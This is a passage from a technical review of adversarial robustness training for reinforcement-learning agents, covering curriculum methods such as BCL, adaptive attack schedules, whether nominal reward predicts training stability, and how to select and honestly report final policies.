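In most cases, BCL also used more training. In BankHeist, it took 60 runs without skipping and about 42 with skipping, compared with 15 for the plain curriculum. The exception is Pong, where BCL with skipping took 18 to 20 runs and the plain curriculum took 25. More training therefore does not explain the difference between 20.9 and −21.0, although the starting policy still might.

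Repeating each phase could help far more than repeating the whole curriculum. Suppose that one run in ten ruins the policy by chance and that later training never repairs it. A curriculum of 22 phases with one run each then succeeds about 10% of the time. Completing that curriculum three times takes 66 runs and gives at least one success about 27% of the time. Running each phase three times and continuing from an undamaged policy also takes 66 runs, but succeeds about 98% of the time.

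This calculation assumes that the tests detect the damage and that failures are independent. If a phase fails because the attack is too strong for any policy the method can produce, all three runs will fail. A fair experiment would compare choosing a policy after every phase with completing three curricula and choosing only at the end. Both methods would start from the RADIAL policy and use the same loss and 66 runs each.

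### The cost of repeating phases

Each Atari run took about 12 hours on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The next table gives the average number of runs in one complete curriculum and the resulting training time, not counting tests.

| Game | Without skipping | With skipping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66 runs, 792 hours | 19.3 runs, 232 hours | 71% |
| Freeway | 51 runs, 612 hours | 24.0 runs, 288 hours | 53% |
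| BankHeist | 60 runs, 720 hours | 41.7 runs, 500 hours | 31% |
| RoadRunner | 36 runs, 432 hours | 20.3 runs, 244 hours | 44% |

The runs within a phase are independent, so a developer with three graphics cards can train all three Pong candidates at once. The 22 phases from 3/255 to 25/255 then take 11 days. The version with skipping takes nearly 10 days on a single card.

Skipping attack sizes accounts for only part of these savings. The version that skips sizes can also end a phase after one good run, while the other always trains all K candidates. In Pong, ending every phase after one run would by itself cut the total from 66 runs to 22, so the rest of the reduction, to about 19, must come from skipped sizes. In the invented example where one run in ten fails, stopping at the first undamaged result takes about 24 runs on average and succeeds as often as the full 66.

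The savings are smaller on BankHeist because its candidates often miss the thresholds. Its 41.7 runs over 12 phases average about 3.5 runs per phase if the curriculum skipped no sizes, and more if it skipped any.

The drawback of stopping early is that it accepts the first adequate result instead of looking for the best. If the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. Noise in the tests reduces this gain to only about 0.6 standard deviations for the best measured score of three, if the noise is as large as the true differences. Developers can use the runs they save by stopping early in a later phase where results vary more.

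### When repeated runs add little

Repeated runs help only if their results differ by more than the measurement error. Wu and Vorobeychik found PPO training stable enough to train one candidate per phase (K = 1). In Jumper, their curriculum went from 1/255 to 40/255 in four runs of 34 hours each. Training three candidates in every phase would have raised the total from 136 hours to 408.

The scores of the three Jumper curricula that began from the ordinary policy had a standard deviation of 0.12 on the training levels at 20/255. That is about the same as the standard error of each score, so there was little real difference between the curricula. The scores of the three BankHeist curricula without skipping had a standard deviation of 272 at 15/255, far above the largest standard error of 24. These figures compare complete curricula, but developers can make the same check within a phase by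 training three candidates and comparing the standard deviation of their scores with the standard errors.

K = 1 was riskier at some attack sizes than at others. At 40/255, the same three Jumper policies scored 7.84, 7.64 and 5.97. Running the last phase again might have improved the weakest policy, so it makes sense to keep K = 1 while results agree and add runs when a score falls unexpectedly.

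The curriculum also makes little difference in some tasks. In FruitBot, policies trained directly at 20/255 averaged 23.8 at that size, while those trained through the curriculum, starting from the ordinary policy, averaged 25.0. In Jumper at 40/255, the averages were 3.8 and 7.2, so the curriculum helped there even with one run per phase.

### Letting performance set the difficulty

BCL moves to a larger attack size after at most K runs, even if no candidate meets the thresholds. Other methods adjust the difficulty during a run based on how well the agent is doing.

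In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) adjust how often attacks occur but keep their size fixed. The attacks change the robot's actions, not its observations. In an attacked episode, each joint's force is too strong or too weak by a constant percentage, up to 30% in Hopper and HalfCheetah and 50% in Ant. The robot first learns from recorded data without attacks, then trains in the simulator with attacks in a fraction q of the episodes.

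After each periodic test, the method updates q:

change in q = η · (new smoothed score − previous smoothed score)

new smoothed score = β · latest score + (1 − β) · previous smoothed score

The frequency of attacks therefore rises and falls with performance. The method keeps q between 0 and 1. The step size η is 1.0 for Hopper, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.3 for Ant. With β = 0.9, the latest test has 90% of the weight, so a lucky test can noticeably raise q.

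As long as q stays between its limits, its total change equals η times the total improvement in the agent's score since the start. If the score levels off, so does the frequency of attacks. More frequent attacks also lower the score, because the tests use the current value of q. The rule therefore tends to settle at a difficulty the agent can handle and may never reach the level the developer wants.

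Ayabe and colleagues compared this rule with a steady increase in q that gave the same average exposure to attacks. The table shows nominal and attacked scores after 3 million training steps, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Robot | Steady increase | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 76.5 / 79.1 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 88.7 / 76.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
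| Ant | 123.7 / 117.7 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

The adaptive rule gave higher nominal scores than the steady increase on all three robots, and similar scores under attack. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the steady increase's lower nominal scores to the store of past experience, which fills up with attacked episodes and leaves the agent less practice in normal conditions.

Choosing among checkpoints still matters under an adaptive rule. In Hopper, the nominal score was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million. The steady increase gave a higher nominal score at 2 million steps, 86.8. Keeping only the adaptive rule's checkpoint from 2 million steps, rather than the one from 1 million, would have lowered the nominal score by about a quarter and raised the score under attack only from 87.9 to 88.2.

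Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, vary how well the attacker chooses its moves. Their attacker is a learned policy that pushes on a simulated robot while the robot learns its task. A parameter called the temperature, α, controls how often the attacker picks the most harmful push. The probability of a push is proportional to

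exp(−robot's expected reward after the push / α)

Suppose one push would leave the robot with an expected reward of 8 and another with 10. At α = 10, the attacker chooses the more harmful push 55% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. At α = 1, it does so 88% of the time, and at α = 0.1, almost always.

Training starts with a nearly random attacker and lowers the temperature step by step. Each change must be small and must keep the robot's expected reward above a minimum. This minimum resembles BCL's thresholds, but BCL moves on after K runs even if a threshold isn't met, while here a shortfall prevents the temperature from being lowered further.

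Reddi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training without an attacker on 15 control tasks. Policies trained with the method earned 4.2% more reward against a new attacker trained specifically to defeat the finished policy. They earned 48.7% more when the researchers removed the attacker and changed physical properties such as mass and friction.

They also applied the same automatic rule to the attacker's maximum force, which is closer to the attack size that BCL increases. This did worse than ordinary training on both tests, by 14.7% and 3.3%. A minimum reward therefore does not guarantee a good curriculum, because the result also depends on which property of the attack increases. The finding may not apply to attacks that alter observations, since the attacker here pushes on the robot and learns alongside it.

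*Reward-Preserving Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea on a finer scale by adjusting the attack size at every step of an episode. All three adaptive methods work within a run, while BCL chooses between runs, so a developer could combine them by training several candidates with an adaptive attack and continuing from the best. The test should use the same fixed attacks for every candidate, because otherwise a policy whose training attacks stayed weak would look better than it is.

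## Does high nominal reward predict stability in later training?

Continuing from the best of several candidates helps only if the score predicts which ones will train well. Wu and Vorobeychik call nominal reward "crucial" to BCL's score, because a policy with high nominal reward "tends to show considerably better stability in subsequent curriculum training". They give no figures for this observation and report no curriculum that leaves nominal reward out of the score, so their results cannot show how much worse BCL would do without it.

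The weak version of the claim is that a sharp drop in nominal reward is a warning that a policy is failing. The strong version is that higher nominal reward is better throughout the range, so a BankHeist policy with 1,300 points is a safer starting point than one with 1,250. BCL's score relies on the strong version because it counts every extra nominal point equally.

The score also assumes that nominal reward adds information beyond attacked reward. The true attacked reward can never exceed nominal reward, so a candidate whose nominal reward has collapsed also has a low attacked reward, and a score based on attacked reward alone would usually reject it. The nominal term matters mainly for comparing candidates whose nominal reward has not collapsed, or when attacks are so large that every candidate's attacked reward is close to the minimum.

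### The closest thing to a test

Wu and Vorobeychik ran two kinds of curriculum with the RADIAL loss. They had noticed that nominal reward did not tend to rise during this training, and that when it dropped sharply, robustness often dropped too as the network began to collapse. They therefore used nominal reward alone to decide when to repeat a phase.

Both kinds of curriculum start from the released RADIAL policy and raise the attack size from 1/255 in steps of 1/255. One kind trains once per phase and continues from the resulting policy. The other repeats a phase while nominal reward is below a floor, such as 20 in Pong or 1,200 in BankHeist, for up to three runs in total. It continues from the first run that reaches the floor, or from the run with the highest nominal reward if none does. Training stops when two phases in a row finish below the floor, and the published figures describe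 the best policy from any phase.

The table gives the attacked reward at 10/255 for all three curricula of each kind, with the number of training runs in brackets.

| Game | One run per phase | Up to three runs per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 (10), −20.6 (4), −21.0 (4) | −21.0 (8), 21.0 (21), 21.0 (29) |
| Freeway | 11.9 (6), 33.1 (12), 9.7 (7) | 32.2 (20), 33.4 (18), 32.7 (23) |
| BankHeist | 1,243.0 (10), 59.5 (9), 198.5 (9) | 1,223.5 (18), 1,200.5 (15), 1,161.0 (13) |
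| RoadRunner | 37,865 (13), 45,320 (13), 17,050 (8) | 37,865 (17), 45,320 (17), 37,995 (17) |

In the main results, which report the median curriculum, repeating phases raises the attacked reward from −20.6 to 21.0 in Pong, from 9.7 to 33.4 in Freeway and from 59.5 to 1,223.5 in BankHeist. The BankHeist increase is slightly too large, because 59.5 is the attacked reward of the worst of the three curricula with one run per phase. The median curriculum by Wu and Vorobeychik's scoring formula has an attacked reward of 198.5. In RoadRunner, the median is the same policy in both columns.

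A curriculum counts as a failure here if its policy keeps less than half of its nominal reward at 10/255. Seven of the twelve curricula with one run per phase fail, compared with one of the twelve with repeats. Two RoadRunner curricula are in both groups because they needed no repeats before their best policy emerged. Without them, the failures are seven out of ten and one out of ten. If repeats had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. This is fair evidence that repeating phases with low nominal reward helps, although the test ignores differences between games and another definition of failure could change the counts.

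However, the benefit is not consistent. One of the three Pong curricula with repeats lost every point at 10/255. In BankHeist, the best curriculum with one run per phase beat all three with repeats.

### What the RADIAL curricula leave open

The comparison supports the weak sense of the claim better than the strong one. A Freeway run with a nominal reward of 32.1 ends its phase, even if another run would have reached 33.5. Nominal reward mostly serves to detect failed runs here, and ranks the candidates only when all of them have failed.

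The experiments also don't include a curriculum that repeats phases when attacked reward is low. It might have done as well or better, since it would also have detected the collapsed networks. The results show that repeating bad phases helps, but not that nominal reward is the best way to recognise them.

Part of the benefit comes from training for longer. Two Pong curricula with one run per phase ended after four phases, so they never trained against attacks larger than about 5/255, and their failure at 10/255 is unsurprising. In every game, among curricula with one run per phase, those that lasted longest also have the highest rewards under attack. Repeats help a curriculum last long enough to reach larger attack sizes. They also produce more saved policies from which to report the best.

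BankHeist is an exception. Its third curriculum with repeats scored 1,161.0, although it had no more phases than the two weak curricula with one run per phase. It used 13 runs, and the last two phases must have taken three each because no run in them reached the floor. That leaves seven runs for the earlier phases, so the curriculum had at most nine phases. The RoadRunner counts support this reasoning. Two curricula there took 13 runs without repeats and 17 with them, a difference equal to the four extra runs that the last two phases would require.

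The way the curricula ended is evidence against relying on nominal reward. Training stops after two failed phases, so the first of these must have started from a policy that met the floor. This means that in all twelve curricula with repeats, three runs in a row fell below the floor despite an adequate starting policy. At large attack sizes, this may be because the RADIAL loss no longer works, whatever the starting policy. That is less plausible for the failed Pong curriculum, which had at most four phases and failed at an attack size that other curricula from the same released policy got past. The failed phase started from a policy that scored at least 20 of 21 possible points, so either that policy had a weakness that nominal reward did not reveal or the three runs were unlucky.

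Stability also depends on the training settings. When Wu and Vorobeychik continued training a RoadRunner policy on attacked observations, its nominal reward fell sharply at their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When they started from the same policy but divided the learning rate by 1,000, its nominal reward ended at 42,490, slightly above the initial 41,045.

In RoadRunner, the better-performing policy also gave worse results after further training. Oikarinen and colleagues had released two versions of their RADIAL agent for this game. Wu and Vorobeychik used the second as a benchmark because it performed better, but they started their curricula on attacked observations from the first because it gave better results after further training. They do not specify which rewards made the second version better, so this case is not direct evidence against using nominal reward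 to predict stability in later training.

Only one of the three BankHeist policies from RADIAL curricula with repeats was trained further on attacked observations. It had the lowest nominal reward of the three, 1,225.5, yet it stayed stable for two more phases. It is unknown whether a policy with a higher nominal reward would have led to a better result.

### Two starting policies in Procgen

The Procgen experiments compare starting policies more directly. In the Jumper comparison, curricula that began from the ordinary PPO policy did better at 20/255 than those that began from the RADIAL policy. The next table adds FruitBot and the final nominal rewards to that comparison. All figures are for the training levels, and the final rewards are averages over three curricula.

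| Game and starting policy | Nominal, start | 20/255, start | Nominal, end | 20/255, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, ordinary PPO | 30.20 | −0.72 | 31.60 | 24.95 |
| FruitBot, RADIAL | 28.03 | −1.64 | 31.13 | 21.86 |
| Jumper, ordinary PPO | 8.69 | 3.61 | 8.84 | 8.51 |
| Jumper, RADIAL | 6.59 | 2.45 | 8.17 | 7.91 |

In FruitBot, all three curricula that started from the ordinary policy beat all three that started from the RADIAL policy at 20/255. The averages differ by 2.9 standard errors, calculated from the variation between curricula. In Jumper at 40/255, the average is 7.15 from the ordinary policy and 6.80 from the RADIAL policy, a difference of half a standard error. The least robust of the six Jumper policies started from the ordinary one.

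The cause of the FruitBot difference is unclear because the ordinary policy also started out more robust at every attack size in the results table. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the Jumper result to both the RADIAL policy's lower nominal reward and its lower robustness at 20/255 and above. The curricula also began at different attack sizes. In FruitBot, they started at 0 for the ordinary policy and 6/255 for the RADIAL policy. In Jumper, they started at 1/255 and 9/255, respectively.

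None of the twelve curricula collapsed. In Jumper, the RADIAL policy started with lower nominal reward, but further training raised it from 6.59 to an average of 8.17. Starting from a worse policy may have led to a worse result, but there is no sign that it made training unstable.

### Why nominal reward might matter

The best-supported explanation is that low nominal reward is an early sign of a damaged network. This matches what Wu and Vorobeychik observed in RADIAL training, although they did not count how often nominal reward and reward under attack fell together. On this account, choosing by nominal reward avoids continuing from a network that has already begun to fail, but high nominal reward does not itself cause stability.

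Nominal reward may also be a more reliable measurement than attacked reward. Gradient masking can inflate attacked reward but doesn't affect nominal reward, and nominal reward sometimes varies less by chance. For one BankHeist policy trained with skipping, the standard error over 20 episodes is 9.5 for nominal reward and 105.6 for attacked reward at 15/255. A precise measurement can predict later training better than a noisy one, even if it measures something less important. Nobody has tested whether this happens in BCL.

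Another possibility is that a weak policy gathers poor training data. An agent that loses early rarely reaches the later parts of a game, so its store of past experience contains few examples of them. BCL's settings could make this worse. In training on attacked observations, learning begins once the store holds 256 experiences, compared with 50,000 in the original RADIAL method. If each phase starts with an empty store, the first updates depend entirely on what the starting policy has just seen. But BCL's small store soon replaces old experiences, so a policy that recovered quickly would soon be training on better data. This explanation is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by starting two copies of the same policy with different stores of experience.

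A policy with low nominal reward could also be stuck at one of the stationary points that Li, Lv and colleagues described. That would explain why a policy might not improve, but not why it would collapse, and the RADIAL policy in Jumper still improved. Their argument is about policy-gradient methods, so applying it to BCL's Q-networks is also a conjecture.

The remaining explanation concerns value estimates that no longer fit when the attack changes. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, studied simulated drones that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies their satellite navigation. They measure forgetting between training stages through the temporal-difference error, which for a Q-network is

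error = reward + γ · estimate for the next observation − estimate for the present one

An accurate value network has errors that average zero. If a new training stage greatly changes the distribution of errors, the old estimates no longer suit the new conditions. Panda and colleagues measure this change by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the errors from one stage would have to shift to match those of the next. For example, errors of −1, 0 and 1 are a distance of 2 from errors of 1, 2 and 3. Their method trains against increasingly strong attacks and keeps this distance small, using the previous stage's value network as a reference.

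With fixed false signals, the method completed 99% to 100% of missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline. A baseline without robust training did better than the robust one but considerably worse than the new method. These results make the explanation plausible, but they do not separate the effect of consistent value estimates from that of the curriculum.

If mismatched estimates are the main cause of instability, nominal reward is a poor way to detect it. Adding 100 to every Q-value doesn't change the agent's actions, so its nominal reward stays the same. But with γ = 0.99, it lowers every temporal-difference error by 1, which equals the reward for a point in Pong. Two policies with identical nominal rewards can therefore get very different updates when training resumes.

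### Equal rewards, unequal stability

Pong is the clearest case where nominal reward cannot help choose a policy, because almost every policy scores the maximum of 21.0. BCL still improved robustness most in Pong, so it can work very well when nominal reward contributes little to the ranking.

Ordinary training, without attacks, provides stronger evidence that policies with equal reward can differ in stability. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) examined the return landscape, which maps a network's weights to the total reward the resulting policy earns. They studied how much that reward changes after one more update.

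Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, trained with PPO, TD3 and SAC, which all suit continuous control. They used 20 runs of each method and ten checkpoints from each run. From every checkpoint, they made 1,000 separate updates, each with a different batch of data, and ran each updated policy for 1,000 time steps. They counted an update as a failure if the reward fell below half the most common reward for that checkpoint.

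Policies with similar average rewards had very different failure rates. For some, almost no update caused a failure, while for others up to roughly 10% did. Rahn and colleagues found similar variation on other simulated robots and on Atari games.

The failures were sudden. In Walker2d, an updated policy usually earned reward at the same rate as its successful counterpart until it made a misstep and fell, which ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. A small change in the weights was enough to make an otherwise competent policy fail.

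Choosing the policy with the highest nominal reward can favour a fragile policy over a stable one. In an invented example, one policy earns 3,600 before and after every update. Another earns 4,000 before the update and after 90% of updates, but 0 after the other 10%. Both average 3,600 after an update, but the second scores higher in a test before the update. Rahn and colleagues show something similar in Hopper, where two policies trained with SAC had similar rewards. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to failure, while the other had an upright gait that could be slower but was very stable.

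Stability can also improve without a large loss of reward. Rahn and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of policies that had similar rewards but different failure rates, varying the proportions. If both policies came from the same run, the mixtures moved from the unstable region to the stable one without a large drop in reward, even when at least 100,000 updates separated the pair. If the policies came from different runs, the reward usually collapsed at mixtures between them. BCL's candidates share a starting policy but train separately, so it is unclear which case they resemble.

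Rahn and colleagues then modified TD3 to reject any update that made the worst outcomes of the next update substantially worse. Over 40 updates, this reduced the failure rate more than ordinary TD3 did. Checking every update this way requires many extra episodes, but checking each candidate once at the end of a phase would be practical.

Stability also differs between training methods. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far a policy that has solved a task can be altered before half of its 64 altered copies can no longer do it. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random variations, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the exact measure.

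These findings show that nominal reward misses an important part of stability, especially among policies that already perform well. They don't refute Wu and Vorobeychik, who claim only a tendency, and policies with very low nominal reward may still be less stable on average. A single update or a random change to the weights is also much milder than training for 4.5 million frames against a larger attack, and the next update may repair the harm.

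### The missing experiment

BCL's training records may already contain some of the evidence. The curricula on attacked observations without skipping comprise 639 runs over 189 phases, but the published tables cover only the final policies. With the full records, one could compare the nominal reward of each of 177 chosen candidates with the outcome of the next phase. An experiment would still be necessary, because the records could not show what would have happened to the rejected candidates, and there are only three such curricula per game at each attack size.

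The experiment should continue every candidate, including those that a selection rule would reject. BankHeist is a suitable game because its nominal rewards vary more than Pong's. One version would have these steps:

1. Train 20 candidates from the same policy, at the same attack size and with different random seeds.
2. Measure the nominal reward of each candidate, and its attacked reward under the full suite.
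3. Continue each candidate six times through the next phase, with identical settings and no further selection.
4. Count how many continuations collapse, using a definition fixed in advance.
5. Form every possible group of three candidates, apply each selection rule to each group, and average the collapse rates of the candidates it picks.

The rules to compare are highest nominal reward, highest attacked reward, BCL's combined score and a random pick. There are 1,140 possible groups of three, so the same continuations can serve all four rules. Researchers should report collapses in nominal reward and in attacked reward separately, because the choice of definition could otherwise favour one rule. For example, a candidate just above a nominal floor is more likely to fall below it by chance.

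This design takes 140 runs of 12 hours each. The total of 1,680 hours, or just under nine days on eight graphics cards, is about 2.3 times the training time for one BankHeist curriculum without skipping.

Twenty candidates are enough to detect only a strong relationship. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between nominal reward and later stability, but the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 candidates. The 1,140 groups do not increase the sample size, because they all reuse the same 20 candidates. Nominal reward and reward under attack may also be correlated, so the analysis should check whether nominal reward still predicts collapse among candidates with similar reward under attack.

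With little extra work, the experiment could also test another predictor of collapse, the policy's failure rate after a single update. Before training a candidate further, researchers could make 100 different updates, each starting from the same policy, and run each resulting policy for one episode, as Rahn and colleagues did on a larger scale. If the failure rate predicts collapse much better than nominal reward does, developers should measure it directly.

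A second game should test the case where reward under attack gives little information. RoadRunner at an attack size of 15/255 would suit this, because many policies score close to 0 under attack while their nominal rewards differ by thousands of points. If nominal reward predicts stability only in such cases, its weight in choosing a policy between phases should increase with the attack size. If only very low nominal reward predicts collapse, requiring a minimum nominal reward would suit that choice better than BCL's fixed weight of one half.

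## Choosing and reporting the final policy

After training, a developer must decide which saved network to deploy, and anyone who publishes the work must decide which scores to report for the method. The best network is the right one to deploy, but its score during selection is usually too high and is a poor guide to what another run of the method would produce.

### The last checkpoint or the best one

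Adversarial training can pass its best point well before the end, so the last checkpoint may not be the best one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this for image classifiers in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. As the networks trained on attacked images, their error on attacked training images kept falling, but their error on attacked test images reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Stopping early matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time.

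The evidence for reinforcement learning is indirect. A classifier sees the same images repeatedly, while an agent keeps collecting new experience, so it has less opportunity to memorise its data. Even so, the last policy can be bad. Wu and Vorobeychik reported the best policy along the path of their plain curriculum because the final one performed so poorly. They did not have to do this for BCL on attacked observations. But the plain curriculum also raised the attack size in every phase, so the final policy's poor performance may be due to the larger attacks rather than the extra training.

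FruitBot is a closer parallel. Once random-start FGSM no longer hurt the FruitBot agent, further training on that attack made the agent less robust. It had overfit to one attack rather than to a fixed dataset. In both cases, the measure used in training looks excellent while robustness declines.

To test directly for robust overfitting, researchers would hold the attack size constant, train for much longer than usual, and run an attack not used in training on checkpoints from the whole run. A developer can do a smaller version of this test by saving checkpoints at regular intervals and comparing them at the attack size expected in deployment. If the last checkpoint is clearly worse than an earlier one, the earlier one is the better choice. If they differ by no more than chance would explain, the last one is a reasonable default, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably high partly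 by luck.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A measured reward is the true reward plus an error that depends on which episodes were sampled. The candidate with the highest measured reward is often good, but it has usually been lucky too. Suppose several candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. With two candidates, the scores differ by 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, on average. The higher score is half that gap above the midpoint, so it overstates the true reward by 0.56σ on average. With three candidates, the average excess is 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ, and it keeps growing slowly as candidates are added.

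| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the highest score | With σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 56 points |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 85 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 116 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 154 points |
| 25 | 1.97σ | 197 points |

If every candidate has a true reward of 1,000 and σ is 100, the best of three will score about 1,085 on average, and the best of five about 1,116. A σ of this size is realistic. In BankHeist, one BCL policy trained with skipping has a reward of 586.5 at 15/255, with a standard error of 105.6.

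The excess is smaller when the candidates really differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. If their true rewards have a standard deviation of τ, the average excess for the best of three is

0.85 · σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

When σ and τ are both 100, the winner's score is about 60 points too high. Raising τ to 300 reduces the excess to 27 points.

This calculation also applies to the plain curriculum, whose published result in Pong is the best of up to 25 policies. Reporting the best of these policies favours the plain curriculum over BCL, so it cannot explain BCL's lead.

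### A fresh evaluation of the winner

The remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new episodes and report only the new result. Errors in the old scores affected which policy was chosen, but they don't affect the new episodes. Averaging the old and new scores would bring back part of the overestimate. The new score will usually be somewhat lower, which doesn't mean that the policy has become worse.

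The reward of the BankHeist policy with the standard error of 105.6 has a standard deviation of about 472 across episodes, so reducing the standard error to 30 would take around 250 episodes. Running that many for every candidate would take a lot of compute, but it is manageable for one or two. If the developer retests the two leaders and picks the better one, the remaining excess is at most about 17 points on average.

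Testing the chosen policy on new episodes corrects only for luck in the original episodes. It doesn't help if the attacks used for selection miss a weakness, so the fresh evaluation should include at least one attack that wasn't used to choose the policy. For example, under PGD at 20/255, one of three Pong policies from the RADIAL curriculum (one run per phase) scores 12.9 and the other two lose every point. A developer who selected by PGD would choose the first policy, and new episodes with PGD would confirm its score. Random-start FGSM reduces that policy's score to −21.0, the same as the others.

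A developer who rejects a policy because of its results under the held-out attack has used that attack for selection. The developer then needs to test the replacement policy with another attack, or at least with new settings and random starts. Keeping more than one attack in reserve is therefore worthwhile.

### The best run for deployment, the median run for a method

Repeated training runs involve a different kind of luck. A network that turned out well by chance is still a good network to deploy, but training another with the same method may produce a worse one.

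The three BankHeist curricula of BCL on attacked observations, without skipping, show the difference. The last column is BCL's final score.

| Run | Nominal | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,295.0 | 807.5 | 693.0 | 248.5 | 1,878 |
| 2 | 1,330.5 | 1,022.0 | 956.0 | 720.0 | 2,230 |
| 3 | 1,285.5 | 1,143.5 | 988.5 | 250.5 | 2,080 |

Run 2 has the best score and run 3 has the median. An engineer who has all three networks and expects attacks of 15/255 should deploy run 2, which scored 720.0 points under that attack. Someone who plans to train only once should expect a score closer to the median run's 250.5, since two of the three runs ended near that figure.

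By the formula above, luck in the test episodes inflates the best run's score by only about 2 points, because the runs' standard deviation of 272 at 15/255 is far larger than their standard errors. But if the results of different runs followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the best of three would exceed the method's average by about 230 points. Evaluating run 2 again would probably confirm its 720.0 points, but it could not show that the method usually reaches that score.

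With skipping, the best-scoring BankHeist run earns less reward under attack at 15/255 than the median run (470.5 compared with 586.5), though the difference is only about one standard error. A published table that labels a run "best" or "median" should therefore also give the scoring rule.

The rule can also change which run is the median. Among the three RoadRunner runs with skipping, run 2 is the median by BCL's final score, so the published nominal reward is 44,275. If the runs were ranked by mean attacked reward alone, run 1 would be the median and the reported nominal reward would be 53,225.

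Reporting the median run avoids most of the overestimate that comes from picking the best one, but with three runs the median is a rough estimate. The range from the lowest to the highest of three independent runs contains the method's true median only 75% of the time, compared with about 97% for six runs. Publishing the result of every run takes little effort and lets readers see how uncertain the median is.

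### How papers choose the agents they report

Papers differ in how many agents they train and how they choose which to report in their tables. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), one of the most recent examples, introduces a training method called Advis. The next table compares its selection rule with those in two earlier papers. SA-DDPG applies the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO to DDPG, a method that learns a single action for each observation.

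| Results | Agents trained | Agent in the table | Example: nominal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues | At least 15 for each robot | One agent, with box plots of the repeated runs | Humanoid, SGLD: 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues | 11 for each setting | Median by reward under the strongest attack | Hopper, SGLD: 3,068 / 1,609 |
| BCL, Wu and Vorobeychik | 3 curricula | Median by nominal plus mean attacked reward | BankHeist, no skipping: 1,285.5 / 250.5 |
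| Advis, Andam and colleagues | A grid of settings, with 3 seeds | Best under attack after a check of nominal reward | Hopper: 2,600 / 1,569 |

Zhang and colleagues state the selection rule beside their SA-DDPG results but not their SA-PPO results. The box plots partly make up for this by showing the median, quartiles and extremes of the repeated runs, so a reader can judge whether the agent in the table is typical. The median and both quartiles of reward under the strongest attack were higher for SA-PPO than for ordinary PPO, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky run. The comparison was also fair to ordinary PPO, because both methods used settings that other researchers had tuned for ordinary PPO. SA-PPO had one extra setting, the weight of its penalty, which Zhang and colleagues chose from six values.

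The SA-DDPG rule ranks agents only by reward under attack. The nominal reward in the table is that of the agent with the median reward under attack, and it may be far from the median nominal reward. BCL's rule uses both rewards, but a large difference in nominal reward can then determine which run represents the method, as in the RoadRunner runs.

Some results come from a single curriculum but are reported alongside medians of three. Wu and Vorobeychik trained the combination of RADIAL and attacked observations only once in each of BankHeist and RoadRunner, starting from the median RADIAL run. These policies keep the most reward at 15/255 in those games and are strong candidates for deployment, but a single curriculum does not show how often the combination works. For ordinary adversarial training at a fixed attack size, Wu and Vorobeychik trained three agents at each of three sizes and reported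 the best of the three medians, which also favours this method in the comparison with BCL.

Even a clearly stated rule does not make figures from different papers comparable. Published rewards for SA-PPO agents in Walker2d under the strongest attack tested were 2,468 in 2020, 997 in a 2025 comparison and 401 in tests by Andam and colleagues. The attacks became stronger, but the agents also differed, and Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator. The fall from 2,468 to 401 therefore does not measure how much the 2020 result overestimated the original agent's robustness.

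### Selecting against thousands of attackers

Advis trains a policy for robustness using episodes collected without an attacker. It first calculates bounds on how far an alteration within ε could shift the policy's output. From these it constructs a pessimistic policy, which gives the lowest possible probability to actions that turned out better than expected and the highest possible probability to the others. Importance sampling then estimates how much reward the pessimistic policy would earn. It multiplies each episode's reward by a weight:

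weight = product over all steps of (pessimistic probability of the action ÷ original probability)

If the ratios in a three-step episode are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25, the weight is 0.5, so a reward of 1,000 counts as 500. The training objective either raises this estimated reward directly or reduces the difference between it and the ordinary reward.

Long episodes make such weights unstable. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 0.00004, and ratios slightly above 1 can give very large weights. Andam and colleagues therefore calculate the weights over short stretches of an episode, use estimators that vary less, and raise the attack size gradually.

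The researchers chose the settings for each method in three stages. They discarded agents with poor nominal reward, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen learned attackers, and then tested the remaining agents against the full set of 2,328, running each attacker for 1,000 episodes. They selected the setting with the best reward under attack. This procedure sets a minimum nominal reward and then ranks agents by reward under attack, but the paper does not report the minimum.

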